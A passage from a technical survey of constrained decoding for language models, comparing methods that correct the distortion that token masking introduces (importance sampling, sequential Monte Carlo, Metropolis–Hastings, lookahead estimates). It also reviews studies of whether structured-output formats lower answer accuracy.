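| Only `AAA`, `AAB`, `ABA` and `BAA` | 0.177 (1.67) | 0.052 (2.14) | 0.000 (3.64) |

Under the first rule, restarting is essentially exact and takes hardly more computation than the compromise. The compromise saves more computation under the second rule, where most strings are invalid.

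### Weighting masked outputs

Importance sampling keeps the mask and corrects its effect afterwards. The software generates several masked outputs, called particles, and gives each a weight equal to its probability under the exact distribution divided by its probability under masking. By the formulas in the previous section, that ratio is (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) ÷ Z_C. Since Z_C is the same for every output, the software can leave it out:

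weight of y = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

Each particle's weight is the product of its valid masses, which masking has already computed. The software then returns one particle at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

"John Small" has a weight of 0.01 and "Mary Jones" a weight of 0.9. With one particle there is nothing to compare, so the result is the same as masking. With two particles, the probability of returning "John Small" falls from 60% to 37%, and with ten it falls to 2.8%. It approaches 1.6% as the number of particles grows. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the exact and masked distributions. Importance sampling therefore needs the fewest particles when masking distorts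 the distribution only slightly.

It also finishes every output before comparing any of them, even if some reached a dead end early on. Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, compares the particles while they are still growing. Loula and colleagues repeat three steps until all particles are complete:

1. Extend each particle by one masked token.
2. Multiply its weight by the valid mass at that step.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old set, in proportion to the weights, and give them all the same weight.

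Suppose six of ten particles start with "John" and four with "Mary". The valid mass at that step was 1, so all the weights are still equal. At the next step, the mask forces "Small" on the first group and "Jones" on the second. The six "John" particles now have a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, and the four "Mary" particles have 0.9 each, or 3.6 together. Each place in the new set goes to "Mary Jones" with probability 3.6 ÷ 3.66, or 98.4%. This exactly matches its conditional probability, but only because the ten particles were split in the same ratio as the masked probabilities.

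The software may skip the third step if the weight is still spread over enough particles. Loula and colleagues measure this spread with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. They suggest resampling when it falls below a threshold such as a third of the number of particles. In the example, the effective sample size is 4.1 and that threshold would be 3.3, so the software would keep the unequal weights for now.

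Resampling makes no difference to a two-word name, but it helps with longer outputs because the software can drop a particle that has reached a dead end and continue a better one. But resampling can only copy beginnings that some particle already has. If all ten particles start with "John", which happens 0.6% of the time, none of them can become "Mary Jones". The software also can't detect a dead end from the weights until the mask starts to remove probability.

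Loula and colleagues estimated how close each method came to its target distribution on one representative problem from each of four tasks, using ten particles and 100 runs. Their target also included slower checks, such as running a partly written program to look for errors. Weighting brought the samples closer to the target on all four problems. Resampling brought them closer still on two and made no significant difference on the others. Ten particles can still produce a poor answer when the target is good. In one *GrammarRL* (2026) test, a version of SMC that also reweighted prefixes with a content check scored 0.236, while greedy decoding scored 0.339.

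Another way to improve SMC is to start with better particles. Dang and colleagues first replaced the usual mask with one that also blocks any token that would leave the output unable to finish within its length limit. With four particles and a limit of 128 tokens, every JSON function call satisfied the constraint, compared with 95.3% under ordinary masking, and the new mask added almost no time.

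They then added an estimate of future validity from a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model that produces each token from one of a fixed number of hidden states. They trained it on text generated by the language model. Unlike the language model, it is simple enough that software can calculate the chance of a valid ending. SMC then needed fewer particles, but generation took about 3 to 10 times as long per token as without a constraint, depending on the number of hidden states. Errors in the hidden Markov model slow convergence but don't change the distribution that SMC converges to, because the importance weights still come from the language model.

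### Estimating valid mass with a few checks

Computing the valid mass exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000. Software can do this quickly for many grammars, but not for an arbitrary check such as a simulation or a validation program. Lipkin and colleagues developed adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which needs far fewer checks.

At each position, the software draws a token from the model's ordinary distribution and checks whether it is valid. If it isn't, the software rules that token out and draws again. The first valid token has the same distribution as one sampled with masking, so this procedure makes masking faster but doesn't correct its distortion. To correct it, the software also estimates the total probability of the valid tokens, which sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) then uses to weight the partial outputs.

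To obtain the estimate, the software continues drawing until it finds a second valid token, which may be the same as the first. Let ψ₀ be the total original probability of the tokens it rejected before the first valid one, and n the number of rejections in both rounds. The estimate is

estimated valid mass = (1 − ψ₀) ÷ (n + 1)

If "Smith" has all the remaining probability, 0.99, at the step after "John", then in 99% of cases the software draws "Smith", rejects it and then draws "Small" twice. This gives an estimate of 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005. In the other 1% of cases, it draws "Small" first, and the estimate is 0.5 or, very rarely, 1. A single estimate is always wrong here, but the average over all cases is exactly 0.01. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased in general, which is enough for SMC to converge to the exact distribution.

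The method typically checked only two or three tokens per position. On a pattern-matching task, drawing tokens this way without the weights took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary. The full correction takes longer because SMC runs several particles. For JSON documents, five weighted particles took 10.5 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a single uncorrected output. The method slows down when many invalid tokens are each about as likely as all the valid tokens combined, because the software has to draw and reject them one at a time.

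### Revising a complete output

Metropolis–Hastings sampling starts with a complete masked output and repeatedly proposes a replacement. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through a series of random changes. In the version of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the software picks a position in the current output, keeps the text before it and generates the rest again with the mask. Every proposal is therefore valid. If y is the current output and y′ the proposal, the software accepts y′ with probability

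min(1, P(y′) × q(y | y′) ÷ (P(y) × q(y′ | y)))

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. If the software rejects the proposal, it keeps y for that step. Z_C would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the rule uses only the model's ordinary probabilities.

If each proposal starts from scratch, q is the masked probability, and the fraction simplifies to the product of valid masses for y′ divided by the product for y. A move from "John Small" to "Mary Jones" always succeeds, since 0.9 is greater than 0.01, while the reverse move succeeds once in 90 attempts. The probability of "John Small" falls from 60% at the start to 36% after one step, 6% after five and 2% after ten.

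Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the total variation from the exact distribution never increases with more steps and eventually reaches zero, provided that the software sometimes restarts from the beginning. They also compared three ways of choosing where to start regenerating the output. After ten steps on small program-synthesis problems, the measured divergence was lower than with masking by an average factor of 2.1 when the position was chosen uniformly at random, 2.4 when it was chosen more often where the model is uncertain, and 5.1 when the software always restarted from the beginning, even though restarting reuses nothing from the current output.

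Those factors don't measure how many times closer the samples came to the exact distribution. The researchers could not compute that distribution, so they measured the KL divergence from the samples to the model's unmasked probabilities. This equals the divergence to the exact distribution plus a constant, −log Z_C. The constant doesn't change how the methods rank, but it makes the ratios hard to interpret.

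Ten steps also require up to ten more generations for each output. Parys and colleagues point out that neither MCMC nor SMC has a principled rule for deciding when the approximation is good enough.

### Estimating future validity directly

Other methods estimate future validity, the factor that masking leaves out, and multiply the masked probabilities by it. Nie and colleagues tested several such estimates. The cheapest is one-step lookahead, which adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be legal after each candidate:

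estimated Φ(v) = sum of p(u) over all tokens u allowed after v

To avoid running the model again, it uses the probabilities for the current position in place of those for the next one. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong. In the two-name example, the model gives "Small" and "Jones" no probability as first words, so the estimate is zero for both "John" and "Mary". Running the model once after each first name would give the correct values, 0.01 and 0.9, because the name ends with the next word. For longer outputs, even this method overestimates the probability of a valid ending, because it assumes every legal next token will lead to one.

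Another way to make the estimate, which takes more computation, is to run the model to the end several times from each candidate and count how many outputs are valid. The table shows the results for strings of balanced brackets, using the toy model from the previous section.

| Estimate of future validity | Total variation from the exact distribution | Extra model runs per position |
|---|---|---|
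| None (ordinary masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step ahead, using current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step ahead, using new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four trial continuations per candidate | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| Eight trial continuations per candidate | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | Computed in advance |

The lookahead that used the least compute reduced total variation by 14%, but increased it by 0.02 to 0.05 on three JSON schemas. In those schemas, one early choice can change which continuations are valid, so the current probabilities are unreliable. The exact calculation reduced total variation on brackets by 97%. The remaining 0.014 comes from estimating the distribution with a limited number of samples.

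The exact calculation uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The software assigns a future validity of 1 to complete valid outputs and works backwards. Each shorter prefix gets the average future validity of its possible one-token extensions, weighted by the probability of each token. For Qwen3-8B and JSON schemas with up to 2,000 valid outputs, this removed the distortion, apart from rounding error. When a closed list is short, a developer can get the same result by computing the model's probability for each complete answer and rescaling those probabilities once. The software has to repeat the work for each new prompt, because the prompt changes the model's probabilities.

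For general grammars, however, the exact calculation is #P-hard. Nie and colleagues show this with a model that gives every symbol the same probability. The future validity of a first symbol is then the number of valid strings of length n that start with it, divided by the number of ways to fill the remaining n − 1 places. Multiplying each first symbol's future validity by that second number and adding the results gives the number of valid strings of length n. A fast way to compute future validity would therefore also be a fast way to count the length-n strings of any context-free grammar. That counting problem is #P-complete, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

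The proof concerns exact answers for arbitrary grammars, so it need not apply to simple rules. For the rule that allowed at most 15 ones in 30 binary digits, the software only had to track the position and the number of ones, because the artificial model's probabilities did not depend on earlier digits. A real language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so two prefixes that are equivalent under the grammar can have different chances of leading to a valid output. Parys and colleagues note that this makes exact sampling difficult even when the rule is a simple pattern.

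Approximate values also have to be accurate where valid endings are rare. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within δ of the true value, the total variation at that step is at most δ ÷ (Φ̄ − δ), where Φ̄ is the average future validity under masking and δ is smaller than Φ̄. In the two-name example, Φ̄ is 0.366, so an error of 0.03 leaves a total variation of at most 0.09. When Qwen3-8B wrote balanced brackets, future validity was about one in ten million, so the bound would apply only if the error were smaller than that.

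Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, called SHIM, to predict whether the finished output will be valid, using information that the masking software already has. A parser tracks which parts of the grammar are complete, and a lexer tracks which words or symbols the current characters could still become. For each grammar, the researchers drew 1,000 outputs from the language model without a mask and recorded the parser state, the lexer state and the chosen token at every position. They labelled each position by whether the finished output was valid, and trained SHIM to predict that label. During generation, the software multiplies the probability of each allowed token by SHIM's prediction.

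The researchers tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for expressions that manipulate binary numbers. A version that used logistic regression, a simple statistical predictor, had a lower KL divergence from the exact distribution than masking on 12 of the 14. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It did better than masking on three of four SQL queries, but worse on the only one that combined two tables. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes per output, while SHIM took three or four seconds.

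These tests probably miss some of the distortion. The researchers compared the methods only on valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples, and rescaled the probabilities within that set. Masking often makes rare outputs too common, and many of those would be missing from the set. The training method also needs enough valid examples. If the model follows a grammar as rarely as it did for the SQLite files, 1,000 samples would contain only about four valid outputs.

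### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Match to the exact distribution | Extra cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact from the first output | On average, 1 ÷ Z_C runs per valid output | Impractical when valid outputs are rare |
| CARS | Exact from the first output | Repeated runs, fewer as the record grows | Gains little when errors share no early text |
| ASAp | Exact only in the limit | A growing record of invalid prefixes | Early outputs can be further off than with masking |
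| Approximately Aligned Decoding | Approximate | Regenerates part of the output after an error | Still makes some unlikely outputs too common |
| Importance sampling | Exact only in the limit | Several complete masked outputs | The number needed grows exponentially with the gap |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Exact only in the limit | Several outputs at once, plus resampling | Cannot recover a beginning that no particle has |
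| Adaptive weighted rejection within SMC | Exact only in the limit | Several outputs, with a few checks per token | Slow when likely tokens are invalid |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Exact only in the limit | Up to one more generation per step | No clear rule for when to stop |
| One-step lookahead | Approximate | Less than half a millisecond per position | Can increase the distortion |
| Exact dynamic programming | Exact from the first output | Model probabilities for every valid prefix | Feasible only for small or very regular sets |
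| Parser-based correction | Approximate | 1,000 training outputs per grammar, then close to masking speed | Needs enough valid training examples |

An exact method can need less computation than an approximate one when the model already follows the rule fairly often. In the SQL experiment by Parys and colleagues, CARS needed 1.11 runs per query, while Metropolis–Hastings and adaptive weighted rejection within SMC each used ten. The CARS samples also had the lowest measured divergence. When valid outputs are very rare, an exact method may return nothing within a reasonable time, and Parys and colleagues suggest using an approximate one.

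## Does correcting the distortion make answers more accurate?

Correcting the distortion raises scores on most tasks with right answers, usually by a few points, but some tasks gain nothing. The experiments compare ordinary masking with methods that approximate the exact conditional distribution. They measure success at a task, and some count only whether the output satisfies the constraint. None measures factual truth by asking a model about the world and checking its answer.

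| Task | What counts as success | Closest kind of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a question into a database query | The query returns the same result as a reference query | Truth about the database's contents |
| Turning a described goal into a formal one | The result is equivalent to a reference | Faithfulness to the description |
| Calling a function for a user | The function and its arguments match a reference | Faithfulness to the request |
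| Finding names in a sentence | The names match a reference list | Faithfulness to the sentence |
| Assigning a subject to a research abstract | The labels match a reference | Faithfulness to the abstract |
| Turning English into sign-language glosses | The words overlap with a reference | Faithfulness to the sentence, measured loosely |
| Completing program code | The code names the right function or passes tests | None |
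| Designing a molecule | A formula rates how drug-like it is | None |
| Writing JSON or text that fits a pattern | The output obeys the rule | None |

### Weighting masked outputs

Loula and colleagues tested importance weights on three of these tasks, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. The database questions came from Spider, a standard benchmark for writing SQL queries. For goal inference, the model translated descriptions of block-stacking problems into a planning language. For the third task, it read 20 example molecules and wrote another in a chemical notation.

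The weighted methods used ten particles. Their score is the average result of returning one particle at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers estimated by repeatedly resampling their results.

| Task | No mask | Masking | Masking with weights | Weights and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 0.531 (0.51–0.55) | 0.559 (0.54–0.58) | 0.597 (0.57–0.62) | 0.596 (0.57–0.62) |
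| Molecules | 0.132 (0.12–0.15) | 0.189 (0.17–0.21) | 0.228 (0.21–0.25) | 0.205 (0.18–0.23) |
| Goal inference | 0.063 (0.05–0.08) | 0.086 (0.07–0.11) | 0.083 (0.06–0.11) | 0.401 (0.34–0.46) |

On text-to-SQL, the mask added 2.8 points and the weights added another 3.8. The extra computation cannot explain the second gain by itself, because picking one of ten masked outputs at random would score the same on average as generating one. With a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, masking raised the SQL score from 0.224 to 0.250, and the weights raised it to 0.301.

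Weights alone did not improve goal inference, but adding resampling raised the score from 0.083 to 0.401. With 50 particles, the scores were 0.069 without resampling and 0.595 with it. Both methods converge to the same distribution, so at least one must still have been far from it, probably importance sampling, which uses weights alone. On the one goal-inference problem where the researchers estimated the distance to the target, resampling brought the samples closer, although that test also included a check on content. The lack of improvement from weights alone is therefore weak evidence that exact conditioning would not help on this task.

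Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be milder in tasks like these than in constrained natural-language writing, because the weights helped less than other parts of their system, often including checks on content. In goal inference, for example, software can simulate the plan in the prompt and check whether it reaches the goal the model wrote. Reranking ten masked outputs with this check raised the score from 0.086 to 0.289 without correcting for masking. For molecules, a validity check raised the masked score from 0.189 to 0.392. Such checks add information that the model's probabilities may lack, while the weights only use those probabilities more accurately.

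### Results from other corrections

Lipkin and colleagues compared masking with adaptive weighted rejection sampling inside sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), using five particles. They used stricter rules for some tasks. For example, the rule for goal inference included the plan simulation, so the scores for that task are not directly comparable with the grammar-only scores above.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | Corrected sampling |
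|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 0.530 (0.50–0.56) | 0.569 (0.54–0.60) | 0.608 (0.58–0.63) |
| Goal inference | 0.032 (0.01–0.06) | 0.180 (0.11–0.26) | 0.528 (0.44–0.62) |
| Molecules | 0.150 (0.10–0.20) | 0.568 (0.53–0.60) | 0.568 (0.54–0.59) |
| JSON, validity only | 0.683 (0.64–0.72) | 0.781 (0.74–0.82) | 0.903 (0.87–0.93) |
| Patterns, validity only | 0.570 (0.52–0.62) | 0.993 (0.98–1.00) | 0.990 (0.98–1.00) |

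The researchers report significant gains over masking on the first two tasks and on JSON. They attribute the lack of gains on molecules and patterns to a better mask, which let a prefix through only if some valid ending existed. The JSON check could miss a violation until later in the document, so masking still produced invalid files. The JSON score measures only whether a file is valid, not whether its values are right, so the gain comes from avoiding those invalid files. Part of the gain on goal inference may also come from avoiding outputs that fail a late check.

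The SQL result is more convincing because rejection sampling, which never uses the masked distribution, scored nearly the same (0.600 with ten outputs). This suggests that the exact distribution is more accurate than the masked one on these questions.

Dang and colleagues found a larger gain on 500 Spider questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 0.598 with one masked output, 0.654 with four particles and 0.672 with eight. Adding their hidden Markov model raised the eight-particle score to 0.691, only about ten more correct answers. Simply blocking beginnings that could not finish within the length limit gave almost the same score, 0.690.

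They also tested 1,000 function calls in JSON, where plain rejection sampling was practical and gave an exact reference. As the number of particles grew, the accuracy of the corrected samples approached that of the reference. With the hidden Markov model, accuracy rose from 0.665 with one particle to 0.715 with eight, but only to 0.716 with sixteen, so more than a quarter of the calls were still wrong.

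Correction can also produce large relative gains on code that uses unfamiliar function names. Li and colleagues correct masking by backtracking, which means reconsidering earlier tokens when later ones turn out to be illegal. They tested it on functions from the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. These functions still work in the second version but need a longer prefix, so a model that starts with the old short name can get stuck, as in the PyTorch example. Backtracking improved accuracy by up to 361% relative to masking, to about 4.6 times the masked score.

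That test was designed to trigger the problem. On real code from GitHub that used the same functions, the largest relative improvement among the models tested was 39%. It was 7.8% on HumanEval and 6.4% on MBPP, two general programming benchmarks.

No comparable accuracy figures exist for SHIM, the parser-based correction. Özgü and colleagues did not report whether its SQL queries returned the right results, so their experiment does not show whether reducing the distortion improved accuracy.

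### Training the model under the constraint

*GrammarRL* takes a different approach and changes the model itself, so that masking works better afterwards. For each training input, the model writes three masked samples and a fourth output by beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at once and continues the highest-scoring ones. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output in two ways, without the mask:

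- The direct score is higher when the output is probable given the input.
- The reverse score is higher when the input is probable given the output, which rewards outputs that preserve information.

Training makes outputs with above-average combined scores more likely and needs no reference answers. After training, the software uses ordinary greedy masking.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of output: glosses (written labels for signs), subject labels for research abstracts, and names in news sentences. Training scored higher than greedy masking on every task and at all three model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, by an average of 9.8 points. The gloss score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, and the other two are versions of F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing items. The researchers also compared training with sampling corrections on the smallest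 model.

| Method | Relative generation cost | Glosses | Subjects | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy masking | 1 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Beam search with masking | About 3 | 0.380 | 0.386 | 0.586 |
| Reranking by reverse score | About 10 | 0.346 | 0.430 | 0.488 |
| Importance sampling with reverse score | About 10 | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| SMC with content checks | About 10 | 0.236 | Not tested | 0.578 |
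| Trained model, default setting | 1, plus training | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |
| Trained model, best setting | 1, plus training | 0.559 | 0.415 | 0.621 |

Training clearly beat every sampling method on glosses. On names, training with the default setting only tied with SMC. Its winning score of 0.621 came from a setting the researchers chose using the same test data, so that score is slightly optimistic. Importance sampling did best on subjects. A trained model also has to be retrained if the grammar changes.

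SMC scored lower than greedy masking on glosses, but this doesn't show that exact conditioning lowers accuracy. SMC also applied hand-written penalties, such as one for a gloss that matched no word in the sentence. And it sampled from a weak model's probabilities, while greedy masking always took the most probable allowed token. Either difference could have lowered the score.

The two rows that use the reverse score give a cleaner comparison, because both methods used the same ten outputs. Reranking kept the output with the best reverse score, while importance sampling also weighted each output to correct for masking. The correction raised the score by 1.2 points on subjects and 2.3 on names, but lowered it by 4.4 on glosses. Each figure is an average over only two test sets.

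### Why fidelity to the model is not truth

Exact conditioning preserves the relative probabilities that the model gives to valid answers, whether those answers are true or false. For a single question, let P(T) be the total unmasked probability of the correct valid outputs and P(F) that of the wrong valid ones. Then:

accuracy under exact conditioning = P(T) ÷ (P(T) + P(F))

Better sampling can bring the software closer to this accuracy but cannot raise it. If the model puts twice as much probability on a false answer as on the true one, a perfect sampler returns the true answer a third of the time.

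Whether that is an improvement depends on how much masking had favoured each answer. With one true and one false valid answer, the correction changes the odds of returning the true one as follows:

corrected odds = masked odds × (W_T ÷ W_F)

Here W_T and W_F are the products of the valid masses for the true and the false answer. The correction helps when the mask removed less probability on the path to the true answer than on the path to the false one.

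Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia and allows only "Canberra" and "Sydney". The model starts with "Canberra" with probability 0.2 and with "Sydney" with probability 0.8. It would stop after "Canberra" 90% of the time, but after "Sydney" only 45% of the time, because it often adds the name of the state. Masking returns "Canberra" 20% of the time. The exact rule gives "Canberra" a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and "Sydney" a weight of 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, so it returns "Canberra" 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36) = 33% of the time. The correction makes the right answer more likely, although the model still favours "Sydney".

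If the software instead returned the answer with the greatest total weight, it would return "Sydney" almost every time, given enough samples. The correction can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to geography. If the model usually added the name of a territory after "Canberra" and ended its answer at "Canberra" only 30% of the time, the exact probability of "Canberra" would fall to 14%, below its masked probability.

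The improvements on text-to-SQL suggest that the model's probabilities were informative there. Loula and colleagues also found that queries with higher weights were more often correct. This pattern might not hold for a less capable model, or for a question that invites a common misconception.

One gloss example from *GrammarRL* shows that a probable output can be poor. Greedy masking started with "THE", which had a probability of 0.82, and the grammar then forced it to write "THEREFORE-DESC". The rest of the output was mostly correct, and it scored 57 out of 100 on BLEU. Beam search avoided that error but replaced three meaningful words with a generic "X" and dropped others. Beam search's output scored only 11, although the original model gave it nearly the same average log-probability per token as the reference (−1.02 compared with −0.98).

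Training gave similar results. The researchers rewarded either the direct score or the reverse score, neither of which compared the output with a correct answer. When they rewarded only the direct score, the 1-billion-parameter model's result on subject labels fell from 0.384 to 0.288. On the names task, its overall result improved, but it left empty 23.7% of the fields that should have contained a name, compared with 8.6% under greedy masking before training. Rewarding only the reverse score reduced this to 2.1%, but the overall result was lower than when only the direct score was rewarded. The researchers suggest that the model was now filling in fields that should have stayed empty, or entering the wrong text.

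Majority voting over several outputs has a similar weakness, because it selects whichever answer the model produces most often. In *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026) ran several masked queries for each Spider question and chose the most common result. Accuracy rose as they added samples, but voting never significantly beat beam search at the same budget and was significantly worse in 11 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that weak constrained models may repeatedly produce the same wrong result, but did not test this.

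Their experiment also shows that a rule can lower accuracy when it excludes correct answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,034 questions with greedy decoding. The grammar raised accuracy from 0.326 to 0.351 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 0.477 to 0.445 at 3 billion and from 0.643 to 0.600 at 7 billion. For the largest model, the grammar corrected 28 answers and made 73 correct ones wrong.

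Chermsirivatana and MacCormick traced the loss to a grammar that left out some ordinary SQL, such as `IS NOT NULL` and lists of values after `IN`. The larger models often wrote correct queries that used these forms, and the mask forced them to switch to something else partway through. Exact conditioning would also give those queries zero probability, but it could shift probability towards a different correct query that the grammar allows. A wider search did recover some accuracy. With the largest model, beam search with four partial outputs scored 0.662, slightly above the 0.643 for greedy decoding without the grammar. The study did not run beam search without the grammar, so it doesn't show how much the missing forms still reduced accuracy.

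## Does the lost accuracy come from the decoder or from the format request?

Since 2024, several studies have found that models answer less accurately when they have to use a structured format. Researchers disagree about whether the mask or the instruction to use the format causes the loss. Most experiments on openly released models suggest that the instruction matters more. The mask usually lowers accuracy only slightly, though a few models become much less accurate with it.

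### The dispute over JSON mode

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers in plain prose with answers in JSON. One condition asked for JSON in the prompt, and another used the JSON mode of the model's interface. The reasoning tasks included GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

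| Task | Model | Plain prose | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally hurt reasoning more. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat prose, which they attributed to the smaller set of possible answers.

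The results in "Let Me Speak Freely?" suggest that the order of the fields, rather than masking, lowered accuracy. In JSON mode, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Last Letter task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before working through the problem. A mask that required the "reason" field first would have prevented this.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, and 49% when the prompt specified a schema. Neither condition used a mask, and almost all of the model's JSON was readable.

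Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's full schema enforcement. The model scored slightly higher with enforcement than with the format request alone on all three reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, for example, it scored 91.7% with the schema enforced, 87.2% with only a request and 94.6% when it answered in prose.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops software for structured generation, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts were not equivalent. The prose prompt specified the expected form of the answer, while the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B said only "You must use the tool". It didn't mention JSON, name the fields or describe a tool.

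Kurt also showed how much the measured accuracy depended on the scoring method. On one set of stored prose answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

He then reran Last Letter with Llama 3 8B, using the same JSON prompt with and without enforcement. The model scored 77% with enforcement and 73% without. This is weak evidence that enforcement helps, because the difference is only about six answers out of 150. The enforced pattern also required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. But the rerun shows that enforcing JSON need not produce scores close to zero.

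### Measuring the request and the mask separately

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the decoder and the format request separately in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used competition maths problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. This gave 72 combinations of model, task and format.

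The format had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in 39 of these combinations. In 36 of them, asking for the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect without a mask, while in the other three it appeared only with the mask. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6.

The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 55.7%. The same models scored 61.5% when they could answer freely. A fuller schema description or worked examples did not close the gap.

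Models may have lost accuracy because they showed less of their working. Of the structured answers, 71% were shorter than the free answer to the same question. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made a response much shorter or much longer, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. The pattern is only a correlation, since a hard question could change both the length of a response and its accuracy.

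The overall average also understates the effect of the mask on some tasks. In the published results for maths problems answered in JSON, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points with the request and a further 4.3 with the mask. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points with the request alone and 22.8 with both, while OLMo 3.1 32B did slightly better with the mask than without it.

### Newer closed models

Lee and colleagues found little or no accuracy loss in three newer proprietary models. Asking for a format without a mask raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano, an older model, lost 5.2 points.

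For Grok and GPT-5.4-nano, much of the gain came from the logic puzzles. The researchers checked a sample of puzzles that each model solved only in the structured format. Most of the free-text failures were genuine reasoning errors, so the template seems to have helped the models work through the clues.

Enforcing JSON did no harm to these three models overall, but GPT-5.4-nano's maths score fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when the interface enforced XML. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers, and its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90.

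The decoder clearly contributed to the loss, because the model lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML but the decoder didn't enforce it. But enforcing XML is not always this harmful. GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and enforcement. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-nano to write structured output mainly in JSON, and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

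### A proof about correct answers

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower accuracy if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. This is because masking never makes a valid output less likely. The correct answer becomes more likely if the mask removes a token the model might have chosen at any step in generating that answer, and otherwise its probability stays the same.

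The proof relies on the researchers' strict scoring, which gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Suppose a model's first token determines whether its response uses the required format, and the mask has no effect after that. The model's responses might then divide as follows.

| Response | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the required format | 20% | 50% |
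| Correct, in another format | 50% | 0% |
| False, in the required format | 20% | 50% |
| False, in another format | 10% | 0% |

Under strict scoring, the mask raises accuracy from 20% to 50%, as the proof predicts, but a person reading the responses would see accuracy fall from 70% to 50%. The proof doesn't limit how often the answers are false. Without the mask, a program would reject 60% of the responses as unreadable and accept a false answer 20% of the time. With the mask, it would accept a false answer 50% of the time.

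The same fact limits how much the mask can lower accuracy under lenient scoring. It applies to complete responses, including any reasoning written inside the format, so correct responses that already fit the rule keep at least their original share of the probability. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most the original share of responses that were correct but broke the rule, which is 50% in the example.

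Seemingly harmless details of a grammar can make a correct response invalid. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for maths problems did not allow the characters `<` and `>` inside text, so a solution containing an ordinary inequality was invalid. Nguyen and colleagues mention another common case, in which a model writes correct JSON but wraps it in Markdown code markers. They advise writing schemas that permit every form the developer would accept as correct.

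The proof does not apply if the constraint excludes the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this case with film reviews. The prompt asked models to label each review "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell from 92.6% to 83.4%, even though they counted any alternative with the right meaning as correct. When the mask allowed the two requested labels, accuracy stayed at 92.6%.

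Something similar can happen with code. *Language Models Need Some Space* reports that rules strict enough to reject some valid programs can make models significantly worse at writing code that does what the user wants.

### Comparisons with the same prompt

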